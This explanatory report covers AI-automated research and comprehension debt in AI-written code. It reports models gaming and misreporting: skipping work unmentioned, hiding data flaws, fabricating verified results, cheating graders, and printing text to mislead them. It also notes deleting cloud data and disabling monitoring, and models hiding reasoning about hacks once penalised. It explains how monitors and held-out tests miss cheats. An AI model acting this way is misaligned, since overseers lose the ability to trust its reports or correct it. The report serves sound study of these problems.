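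The code would pass a test suite, because the data loads correctly and the training code works. Anyone who reruns the winning seed should get the same score, so a reproduction task like those in CORE-Bench wouldn't reveal the problem either. To find the mistake, someone has to ask how many runs the agent made. A fair comparison would use 20 seeds for each method and compare the averages. The difference between the averages would have a standard error of only about 0.3 points and would usually be close to zero.

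A company could write an automatic check for this mistake, but only after someone had thought of it. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree. Bug fixes with good tests are easy to check. Work is much harder to check when experts often disagree, programs can't help, and judging an answer takes almost as much effort as producing it.

### Work that only looks successful

Models seem to behave worse on tasks whose results are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, describes a tendency he calls "apparent-success-seeking": across many kinds of task, the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. This resembles reward-seeking, except that the model aims to look successful rather than to get the reward. Greenblatt doesn't consider it sabotage, and he suspects it comes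 from a mix of habits and motivated reasoning rather than a plan.

Several of Greenblatt's examples come from research. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published finding about language models and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. In another project, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to need several steps of reasoning, but each question gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model output a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, though it identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

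In a third case, one bad result damaged later work. Several agents had tried different ways to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to describe and combine them. One approach blatantly cheated, but the agent didn't flag this in its summary, so he spent time tuning a combination that included it. Other models can also miss cheating when they review work. In his experience, runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better to a reviewer.

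Greenblatt, who had no access to the training, guesses that the cause is how companies grade hard-to-check tasks during RL. He suggests that if a grader can't easily see what is missing, a model may score better by skipping the parts where it would visibly fail and not mentioning them in its report.

The essay is one researcher's account of using two models that are no longer current on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He couldn't always tell bad intent from lack of ability. In April, he estimated a chance of about 70% that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly close to the limit of what the models could do. He thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. Gray Swan's low cheating rates for the newest models fit the predicted reduction, but they come from scenarios that a grader can score,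 so they are little evidence about the tasks that are hardest to check.

### Invented results

Some models have even made up results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, says these models went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI also observed GPT-5.6 Sol "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in internal use.

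In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that this hadn't happened. When someone challenged the claim, the model checked again and found that the script set the answer to the known target value instead of computing it from the integral. This is harder to catch than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures, which came with an empty model file. GPT-5.6 Sol's script ran and gave the expected number, so a test comparing the output with the known value would have passed.

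It isn't clear how often models invent research results. OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions by its staff, let GPT-5.6 Sol continue them, and had a monitor grade the results. About 0.25% contained behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports this as 1 task in 400 and gives made-up research results as an example. But OpenAI's own examples for that level of severity are acts such as deleting cloud data and disabling monitoring. OpenAI says overclaiming success is usually less severe, so the 0.25% could leave out most exaggerated findings and include plenty of misbehavior unrelated to research.

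OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence was partly responsible. It reports that the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. That is an improvement, but the comparison has the same limitation, because the flags cover much more than research.

### Whether models have research judgment

A model that exaggerates its results might still be good at research. Many people have thought that models can run experiments but can't judge which ones are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this belief in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the solutions.

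To separate judgment from coding skill, they split each attempt between two agents. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what the results meant, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding agent. Each attempt could use a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours.

The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at the task:

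compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach it and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model attempt cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

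The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so the best attempt at each task was the best of only about three. But the comparison also favors the humans, because it sets their best attempt against the model's average over several runs. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved much faster at reaching expert results cheaply than at surpassing them.

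TasteVal is good evidence against the general claim that models lack research judgment. At least on small problems with a clear score, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experienced researchers. But Jaffe and Sherburn also count picking worthwhile problems as part of research taste, and their tasks didn't test this because each one supplied the problem.

The transcripts also show a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Doing so would have prevented the false finding about easy examples. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Repeating experiments probably matters less in TasteVal, where a separate test set determines the final score, than in a paper whose readers have to trust the reported comparison.

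Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours of computing may favor adapting known methods.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problem. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models cited varied literature and took up the same tasks as the humans, but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. On matching ideas, they reached about 18% of the human level. Expert reviewers who didn't know who had written each proposal gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the low match wasn't due to the models having better ideas. Compared with human papers from 2026, the models' proposals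 were closest in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. That is roughly the pattern Greenblatt describes, though a polished proposal for a weak idea needn't involve any attempt to mislead.

### The argument that safety research will fall behind

Companies use these models for capability research, which makes AI systems more able, and for safety research, which tries to make them behave as intended and to keep them under control. If specialization helps the first much more than the second, companies could build dangerous systems before they know how to handle them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

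1. RL improves models most at work whose results are easy to check.
2. Much capability research is easy to check.
3. Much safety research is not.
4. Specialization will therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a share *c* of the work is checkable and models make that part *s* times as fast, the whole field speeds up by:

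speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

Suppose 80% of capability research and 40% of safety research is checkable, and models make checkable work ten times as fast. Capability research then goes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.6 times. Even if the checkable part took no time at all, safety research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. These shares are invented for illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

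The calculation also assumes that models give no help with the rest, which takes the premise about RL to its extreme. TasteVal allows a partial test of that premise. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and gave no feedback on scores. The compute multipliers changed as follows:

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
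| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models did about half as well or worse when they couldn't see the score, which suggests that they depend on it. But the newer model's multiplier was 8 times the older model's with the score visible and about 9 times with it hidden, so Anthropic's improvements also helped when the model had no score to follow. The evidence is limited, because it covers four tasks and the declines are not statistically significant. Unlike the hardest safety questions, the tasks also still had a definite score, even when the models couldn't see it.

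If models do help with uncheckable work, the gap between capability and safety research shrinks. In the example, making that work three times as fast would raise the speed-ups to about 6.8 for capability research and 4.2 for safety research. The speed-up for capability research would then be 1.6 times the one for safety research, instead of 2.3 times.

A good deal of evidence supports the claim that capability research is easy to check. Training speed and benchmark scores are numbers, and Claude achieved its 52-fold speedup of a training program on this kind of task. However, a company also has to decide which ideas to try at full size, where a run is too expensive to repeat 20 times, and judge whether a better benchmark score means a better product. TasteVal's tasks needed a single chip and usually took less than ten minutes to score, so success on them may not carry over to those decisions.

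Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve their models' judgment. Greenblatt thinks whether safety research also benefits depends on how they do it. If they collect expert grades for capability tasks, the improvement may not carry over to safety research. If they find training methods that make models try hard at everything, most of the problem could disappear, as long as the models aren't secretly working against them. He is skeptical that commercial pressure alone will be enough, because no product requires a model that can settle confusing questions about controlling systems far smarter than people.

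Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue in *TASTE* that much safety research is hard to score. Researchers often have to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and to detect deception, they have to work out what a model believes and intends. Baig and colleagues had experienced researchers rate safety research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then tested whether models preferred the same proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers.

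That gap overstates how well people judge typical proposals, because the benchmark kept only pairs where the researchers were confident and gave clearly different scores. Before discussion and filtering, agreement between researchers was only 53%. With 92 pairs, each model's result is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

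Plenty of safety research can be scored, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a monitor either catches a planted attack or misses it. Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones also produced a numerical score for a safety question, though the best-scoring method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Safety teams can usually find something to score, but it may not be what they need to know.

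The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Greenblatt himself thinks apparent-success-seeking currently harms safety research only modestly more than capability research, but he expects the difference to grow. He calls the likely result "Slopolis", a situation in which even very capable models produce poor work that looks good wherever checking is hard. More safety research would then appear to get done, but people would have trouble telling how much of it was sound.

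### What safety frameworks require

The leading AI companies have written policies, often called safety frameworks, that call for stronger precautions when models have more dangerous abilities. One of those abilities is automating AI research, because rapid progress could outpace a company's safety work.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must strengthen its security controls at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate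 safeguards.

None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement in July 2026. By November, OpenAI had placed one of their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra, in that tier and GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The High rating didn't prevent Astra's release, since only a Critical rating calls for a halt.

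Anthropic's policy has a similar purpose. Under its 2025 version, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to tighten security and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 finds that the model is still far from being able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

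METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. One task tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments, which is closer to uncheckable research than most benchmarks are. Anthropic says the external testing supported its conclusion, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

The doubling may be close. METR's October estimates for Anthropic would put AI's own contribution at about 1.8 times, but their range is too wide to tell whether the company is above or below a twofold threshold.

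An overall pace is also a poor guide to which research is speeding up. In the example above, capability research goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast, but the average depends on how much of each a company does.

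## What people still understand of code written by AI

Unsound research is easier to catch when someone understands the code behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's invented calculation was discovered only because someone questioned it. As agents write more of the code at AI companies, fewer people may know it well enough to ask such questions.

### Comprehension debt and its neighbors

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands of its code and what it must understand to maintain and check it. The name is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that quick, poor engineering causes later. Comprehension debt also saves a team time at first and adds work later.

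Suppose again that an agent writes a filter to remove examples of cheating from a model's training data. The filter passes its tests, but several things could still go wrong:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical debt | The code is so tangled that even an engineer who knows it well needs days to add a file format |
| Comprehension debt | The code is tidy, but nobody can say why it keeps certain files |
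| Loss of skill | An engineer who used to find faults in such programs can no longer do it without AI |
| Loss of shared knowledge | The only engineer who understood the filter leaves the team |

Technical debt and comprehension debt need different tests. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers added a feature to a Java program, some of them with AI, and other developers then extended the result without AI. This tests how easy the code is to change, which is mostly a matter of technical debt. To measure comprehension debt, researchers have to question the people responsible for the code.

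A team can build up comprehension debt by losing knowledge of its code, or have it from the first day if nobody ever understood the code. Papers use the related term "cognitive debt" in different ways. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, while *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a gap much like comprehension debt.

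The amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of comprehension debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that heavy AI use doesn't imply high debt, and that a single critical component nobody understands can create a lot of it. For example, ten unread lines that decide which alarms reach staff could matter far more than a thousand unread lines that draw charts.

### The safety argument

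The argument that this debt threatens safety has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can correct a system only if someone can tell what its code does.
2. AI writes code faster than people can read it.
3. People's understanding therefore falls behind, and with it their ability to correct the system.

A team can correct some faults in code it doesn't understand, by undoing a bad change or switching the program off. But someone has to notice the fault first, and tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. For example, a monitoring program that ignores one kind of log entry won't crash, so the fault can go unnoticed. Understanding the code matters most for faults like this, including those a saboteur would choose.

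There is good evidence that AI writes code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. If engineers used to spend five hours a week reading one another's changes, reading three times as much code with the same care would take 15 hours. Anthropic later reported an eightfold increase since 2024, which would take 40 hours a week to read.

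AI also frees time that engineers could spend reading code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), a longitudinal study of professional engineers, found that 82% reported spending less time writing code, and that work shifted from creating code to verifying it. A team could also read only the parts that matter most. So the conclusion depends on both the volume of code and how well people understand the AI-written code they do work with.

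### Learning a new tool with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Anthropic ran with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the correct solution on request.

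On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, and those who hadn't averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The group with AI had finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The quiz mainly tested knowledge of the library, so the trial is better evidence about skill than about comprehension debt. It shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they had, and it can't show whether the difference would last, because the quiz came minutes after the task.

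Other trials of AI and learning have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

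The evidence for longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The study inferred AI use from practice records, so other differences between users could explain the pattern.

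### Understanding code one has just produced

Asking people about code they have just worked on gives more direct evidence on comprehension debt. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 48% after using Copilot and 52% after working without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. An earlier version of the study, *Comprehension-Performance Gap In Genai-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, found the same pattern with 18 students.

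With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so growing familiarity with the application may have hidden a loss. The study provides better evidence that passing tests is a poor sign of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got 5 of 15 points on the questions.

A larger experiment did find a loss of understanding. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 people, 14 of them professional developers. Each person had up to 75 minutes for a programming task with AI and up to 75 minutes for another without it. OpenAI's o1 then wrote questions about each person's code, such as where the program performed a certain step or why the person had chosen a certain approach. Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use AI or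 the internet.

With AI, the median score for completing the task rose from 35 to 84 out of 100, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the average loss was about 6 percentage points. This may underestimate the loss, because many people who worked without AI answered everything correctly and could not score higher. The AI-assisted programs were usually longer, but the analysis accounted for length.

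The loss of understanding was greatest on the task where AI helped most, which required a complete test suite. Students averaged 55% correct answers with AI and 93% without. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the result holds more widely, it is especially worrying, because people who don't understand their tests can't judge what a pass means.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a task closer to real review. They had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java function by hand and another with an AI chatbot. Once both functions had passed hidden tests, the researchers planted four bugs in each and asked the person to find them. Participants also searched for five bugs in a function they had never seen:

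| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated search time per bug found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Average time to write the function | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | Not applicable |

A small difference in the chance of finding each bug compounds over several bugs. If the four bugs were equally easy to find and each search were independent, the chance of finding all of them would be 61% in handwritten code, 41% in AI-assisted code and 20% in unseen code.

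AI saved participants ten minutes of writing and added about half a minute to the whole bug search, so the gap in their understanding was small and took little time to make up. Some participants expected the gap to grow in larger programs. Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when people used AI, although they could have spent some of the saved time on it.

A reviewer at an AI company who sees only an agent's finished change may be closer to the last column than to the middle one. Participants in the AI condition had at least written the requests, judged the answers and fitted the code together.

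In both experiments, people used AI as an assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that edited the files itself. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. A comparison group had to write or adapt the code themselves, because their chatbot gave only short, generic examples.

The agent's users completed more of the game but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, its users did only slightly better. They started with better code but understood it less. They knew they understood less and still preferred the agent.

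*Comprehension Debt In Genai-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analyzes 621 diaries that 207 students kept over eight weeks of teamwork, and suggests how such a gap in understanding builds up. Some students accepted code without understanding it, skipped checking it or used code that didn't fit the rest of the project. Some came to depend on AI as their own skills weakened. Others used AI to understand the code better. The diaries are self-reported and there was no comparison group, so the study shows plausible routes to comprehension debt but not how much of it AI caused.

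### Using AI without losing understanding

Anthropic also watched recordings of its trial and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
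| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had it do all the work, and they scored far higher. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or skilled engineers may have asked more questions.

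Other studies also link understanding to active checking. In the Copilot experiment, students with higher comprehension scores went from writing code back to reading it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reading code doesn't fully replace writing it.

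AI can explain its code on request, which partly answers the safety argument. In Anthropic's trial, the best results came from people who asked for explanations. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six agent users who asked for an explanation averaged 64%, while the nine who phrased their requests in technical terms averaged 74%. This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because people may ask for them because they are already lost.

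An explanation's value for safety also depends on the model that gives it. The model may leave a flaw out of its explanation until someone asks about it, as happened with Greenblatt's flawed data, and a second model may miss the flaw too.

Some teams no longer try to understand the code. In an interview for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said that when a bug appeared, people on the team couldn't understand the code, so they had AI diagnose and fix the bug, then reran their existing tests. The software keeps working, but the team has almost no way to notice a bad repair except through those tests.

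### Whether this is a new problem

Even before AI, nobody understood all of a large codebase. Tavantzis and colleagues, who reviewed 76 blog posts, discussions and similar sources, note that developers have always copied code and used libraries they didn't fully understand. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* also accepts that understanding was never complete, and argues that a team needs only enough shared understanding to change its software safely and take responsibility for it. The paper says that with AI, gaps in that understanding can grow faster and be harder to detect.

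It is reasonable for an individual engineer not to understand every part of a codebase, but harder to justify nobody understanding a critical part. A widely used library usually has maintainers who understand it, while a company's own AI-written code may have nobody who does.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explains why a team might not notice that it doesn't understand its AI-written code. Programmers who changed unfamiliar code without AI had to understand it first, or their changes would fail. But a reviewer of AI-written code that already passes its tests can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism and to trust automated advice too much, and AI-written code tends to look plausible even when it is wrong.

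Spinellis draws on general psychology and doesn't measure how people review AI-written code. The experiments suggest that people have some sense of how well they understand the code. In Oertel and colleagues' study, those who rated their understanding higher found bugs faster. Still, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings thought they understood their AI-assisted and handwritten code equally well.

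### Review inside AI companies

Before Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, 16% of its proposed code changes received substantive comments. By March 2026, with agents reviewing nearly every change, 54% did. The agents found something to report in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines. In one case, the agents caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The engineer later said they would have missed it. A person still has to approve each change.

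The increase suggests that people had been missing a lot, although some of the other 84% of changes probably needed no comment. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong, but that measures only false alarms, not how many faults the agents missed. None of these figures measures whether the person who approves a change understands it. An AI reviewer could help by pointing people to the important lines, or it could make them feel safe enough to read less.

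At least one OpenAI product is written entirely by agents. According to OpenAI's *harness engineering*, agents also do almost all of the review of changes to it, and people may review them but don't have to. Across the company, OpenAI has a model review every proposed change. It tuned an earlier version of this reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss somewhat more real faults, because engineers tend to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

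No published study appears to have tested how well staff at an AI company understand the code that trains or monitors its models. The existing experiments involved mostly students or junior engineers, on tasks that took at most an hour or two, with tools much less capable than the agents of late 2026. Experienced staff may read critical code more carefully than a student reads a practice task. But their codebases are much larger and their agents need less help, so the staff have fewer chances to learn how the code works. The experiments are good evidence that people can produce working code without understanding it well, but only weak evidence of how much this happens inside the companies.

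### Specialization or heavy use

The immediate cause of comprehension debt is that people hand over the writing of code and then don't read enough of it. This can happen without a heavily specialized model. Oertel and colleagues used a general Qwen model small enough to run on their own computer, and Balepur and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model from 2025. A team could build up the same debt by accepting large amounts of code from a contractor.

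Specialization reduces people's understanding of code mainly by making them willing to hand more of the work to AI. An equally capable model trained with a different emphasis would presumably write worse code, so companies would use it less for programming and their staff would have to step in more often. This is consistent with the test-writing result, where AI helped most and understanding fell furthest. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could also improve understanding, if its code is closer to what developers expect and therefore easier to follow.

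Training could add to the problem, because a test suite gives readable and unreadable code the same score. Balepur and colleagues found that people using agents understood their code better when it was shorter and comments made up less of it, though this was an exploratory result from 27 people. None of these studies compared the readability of a model's code before and after RL on coding, so it isn't known whether this training makes code harder to understand.

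## Measures that reduce these risks

Removing hacking material from training data, as Moonshot did, makes a model less able to do harm. Most other measures aim to make a model cheat less or to limit the damage if it does. A company can change the training environment, the reward, what the model learns from cheating, or the conditions under which people use the model.

### Sealing the environment

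The most direct way to stop agents from cheating is to remove the opportunity. Thaman tested this on the data and research tasks described earlier, where agents could originally read files meant for the scoring program. The hardened version of the tasks moved those files where agents could not read them, protected the scoring program and rejected any submission that did not follow a strict format. It also checked each step of a job and randomized the intermediate results.

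| | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 83.2% | 82.8% |

Cheating fell by 88%, and the small drop in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. Agents could apparently do most of these tasks without cheating. In the log-searching task, for example, o3 had copied the answers from the grader's folder, but it solved the task properly once the folder was gone.

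The four changes together left 12% of the original cheating, and no single change accounts for that drop. Protecting the scoring program and its inputs cut cheating by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access alone cut it by 36.9%. If those two worked independently, together they would leave about 37% of the original cheating (0.585 × 0.631), so the other two changes mattered as well.

These are ordinary engineering measures, and Thaman notes that public benchmarks rarely use them. But the 0.8% includes only cheats that Thaman's detection rules recognize, so a new kind of cheat in the hardened version might go unnoticed. Thaman also expects hardening to help less as models get better at finding subtle faults.

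Leaked answers are harder to remove than a grader's folder. The Qwen team blocked project histories and downloads but found that this was not enough. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July attack that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task in a very large run can be solved as intended.

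Faulty tasks deserve as much attention as leaks. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected correct answers. One problem asked for a pair of numbers and had infinitely many solutions when the input was 1, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is large. Fixing faulty tests removes a reason to cheat and stops training from penalizing correct solutions.

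### What held-out tests can and can't do

Held-out tests are a common defense against written-in answers. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and checked whether failing them was a good sign of cheating. It wasn't. On the 145 sound problems, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one:

| What a closer look found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt with a mistake | 4 |
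| Makeshift method that worked only on some inputs | 3 |
| Cheating | 2 |

The honest mistakes were programs that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly on the largest input. Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's makeshift programs passed every test because the problem's tests were poorly chosen, and Gemini CLI once edited the test file but still passed the held-out tests. A model that read the code was much better at telling these cases apart, so adding held-out tests to its review helped little.

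This finding is about detecting cheats, and held-out tests may still be useful for scoring. In training, an honest program that fails on large inputs should lose its reward anyway, so the four "false alarms" would do no harm. A solution that hard-codes the visible answers would also lose its reward, which is the main thing a company wants, but copied solutions would still get through.

An AI judge can read the whole program, but a persuasive explanation in the agent's code or comments might sway it. During the July attack, some OpenAI agents printed text meant to mislead the grader they expected to face. It therefore makes sense to use tests to decide whether the program works and an AI judge to look for signs of how the agent got it to work.

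### Penalizing the cheats that a monitor finds

A company can also leave some cheats possible and make them unprofitable. Suppose a cheat always passes the tests, a monitor catches a share *d* of cheats, and each one it catches scores −λ instead of 1. The average score for cheating is:

(1 − *d*) − λ*d*

On a hard task, honest attempts might pass 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 if each pass receives 1. If a monitor catches 80% of cheats but only cancels their reward, cheating still has a higher average reward of 0.2. If each detected cheat instead receives a penalty of 1, the average for cheating falls to −0.6.

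In the experiments described earlier, penalties cut cheating by more than half in Khalifa and colleagues' small model and nearly eliminated the cheating that Qwen's monitor could recognize. However, the formula assumes the monitor catches every kind of cheat equally often. If it always catches one kind and never catches another, its overall detection rate might be fairly high, but training will suppress the first kind and strengthen the second. A larger penalty doesn't help, since it never applies to the cheats the monitor misses.

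The monitor can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that finding a hidden shortcut is often what a good agent should do. Penalizing anything unexpected would train agents to avoid clever solutions as well as dishonest ones, so the people writing the rules have to decide which shortcuts to penalize.

### Why penalizing bad reasoning can backfire

Models often state in their chain of thought that they are going to cheat, so developers can try to reduce cheating by penalizing those statements during training. OpenAI researchers tested this in the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and lowered its score when a second model read its reasoning and flagged an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model kept cheating at a significant rate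 and stopped revealing its plans.

If training penalizes a model for mentioning a trick, an attempt that uses the trick without mentioning it scores higher than one that mentions it. Training reinforces the higher-scoring attempt, so the model becomes less likely to mention the trick but keeps using it. Attempts that don't use the trick also avoid the penalty, but on a hard task they may rarely pass.

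Google later reported an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, so someone who tracked only those words would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

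If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the number of hacks, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking language fell much more than that, which suggests that the model was also saying less about the hacks it still mentioned.

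In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, hacking language stayed about constant, which makes the penalty a likely cause. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to a full-size one. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

Hidden reasoning can also develop without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues saw this when they penalized models for drifting from their starting point. One reader tested a published checkpoint with its reasoning deleted, and the model still cheated in all 20 attempts. A model that has memorized a simple trick may not need to reason about it. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of their cheating.

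It seems best to base rewards on what an agent does and to monitor its reasoning mainly to alert people. This may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning if a company keeps retraining its models until the alerts stop.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

An agent given a broken task usually gets no reward for reporting the problem. After the July attack, OpenAI began expanding its use of graders that also judge how an agent worked. These graders reward the agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

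The reward has to depend on whether the task really is broken. Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance *q* that it is, and would pass with probability *p* if it weren't. If a correct report earns *r* and a false one earns nothing, reporting has the higher average when:

*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *p*

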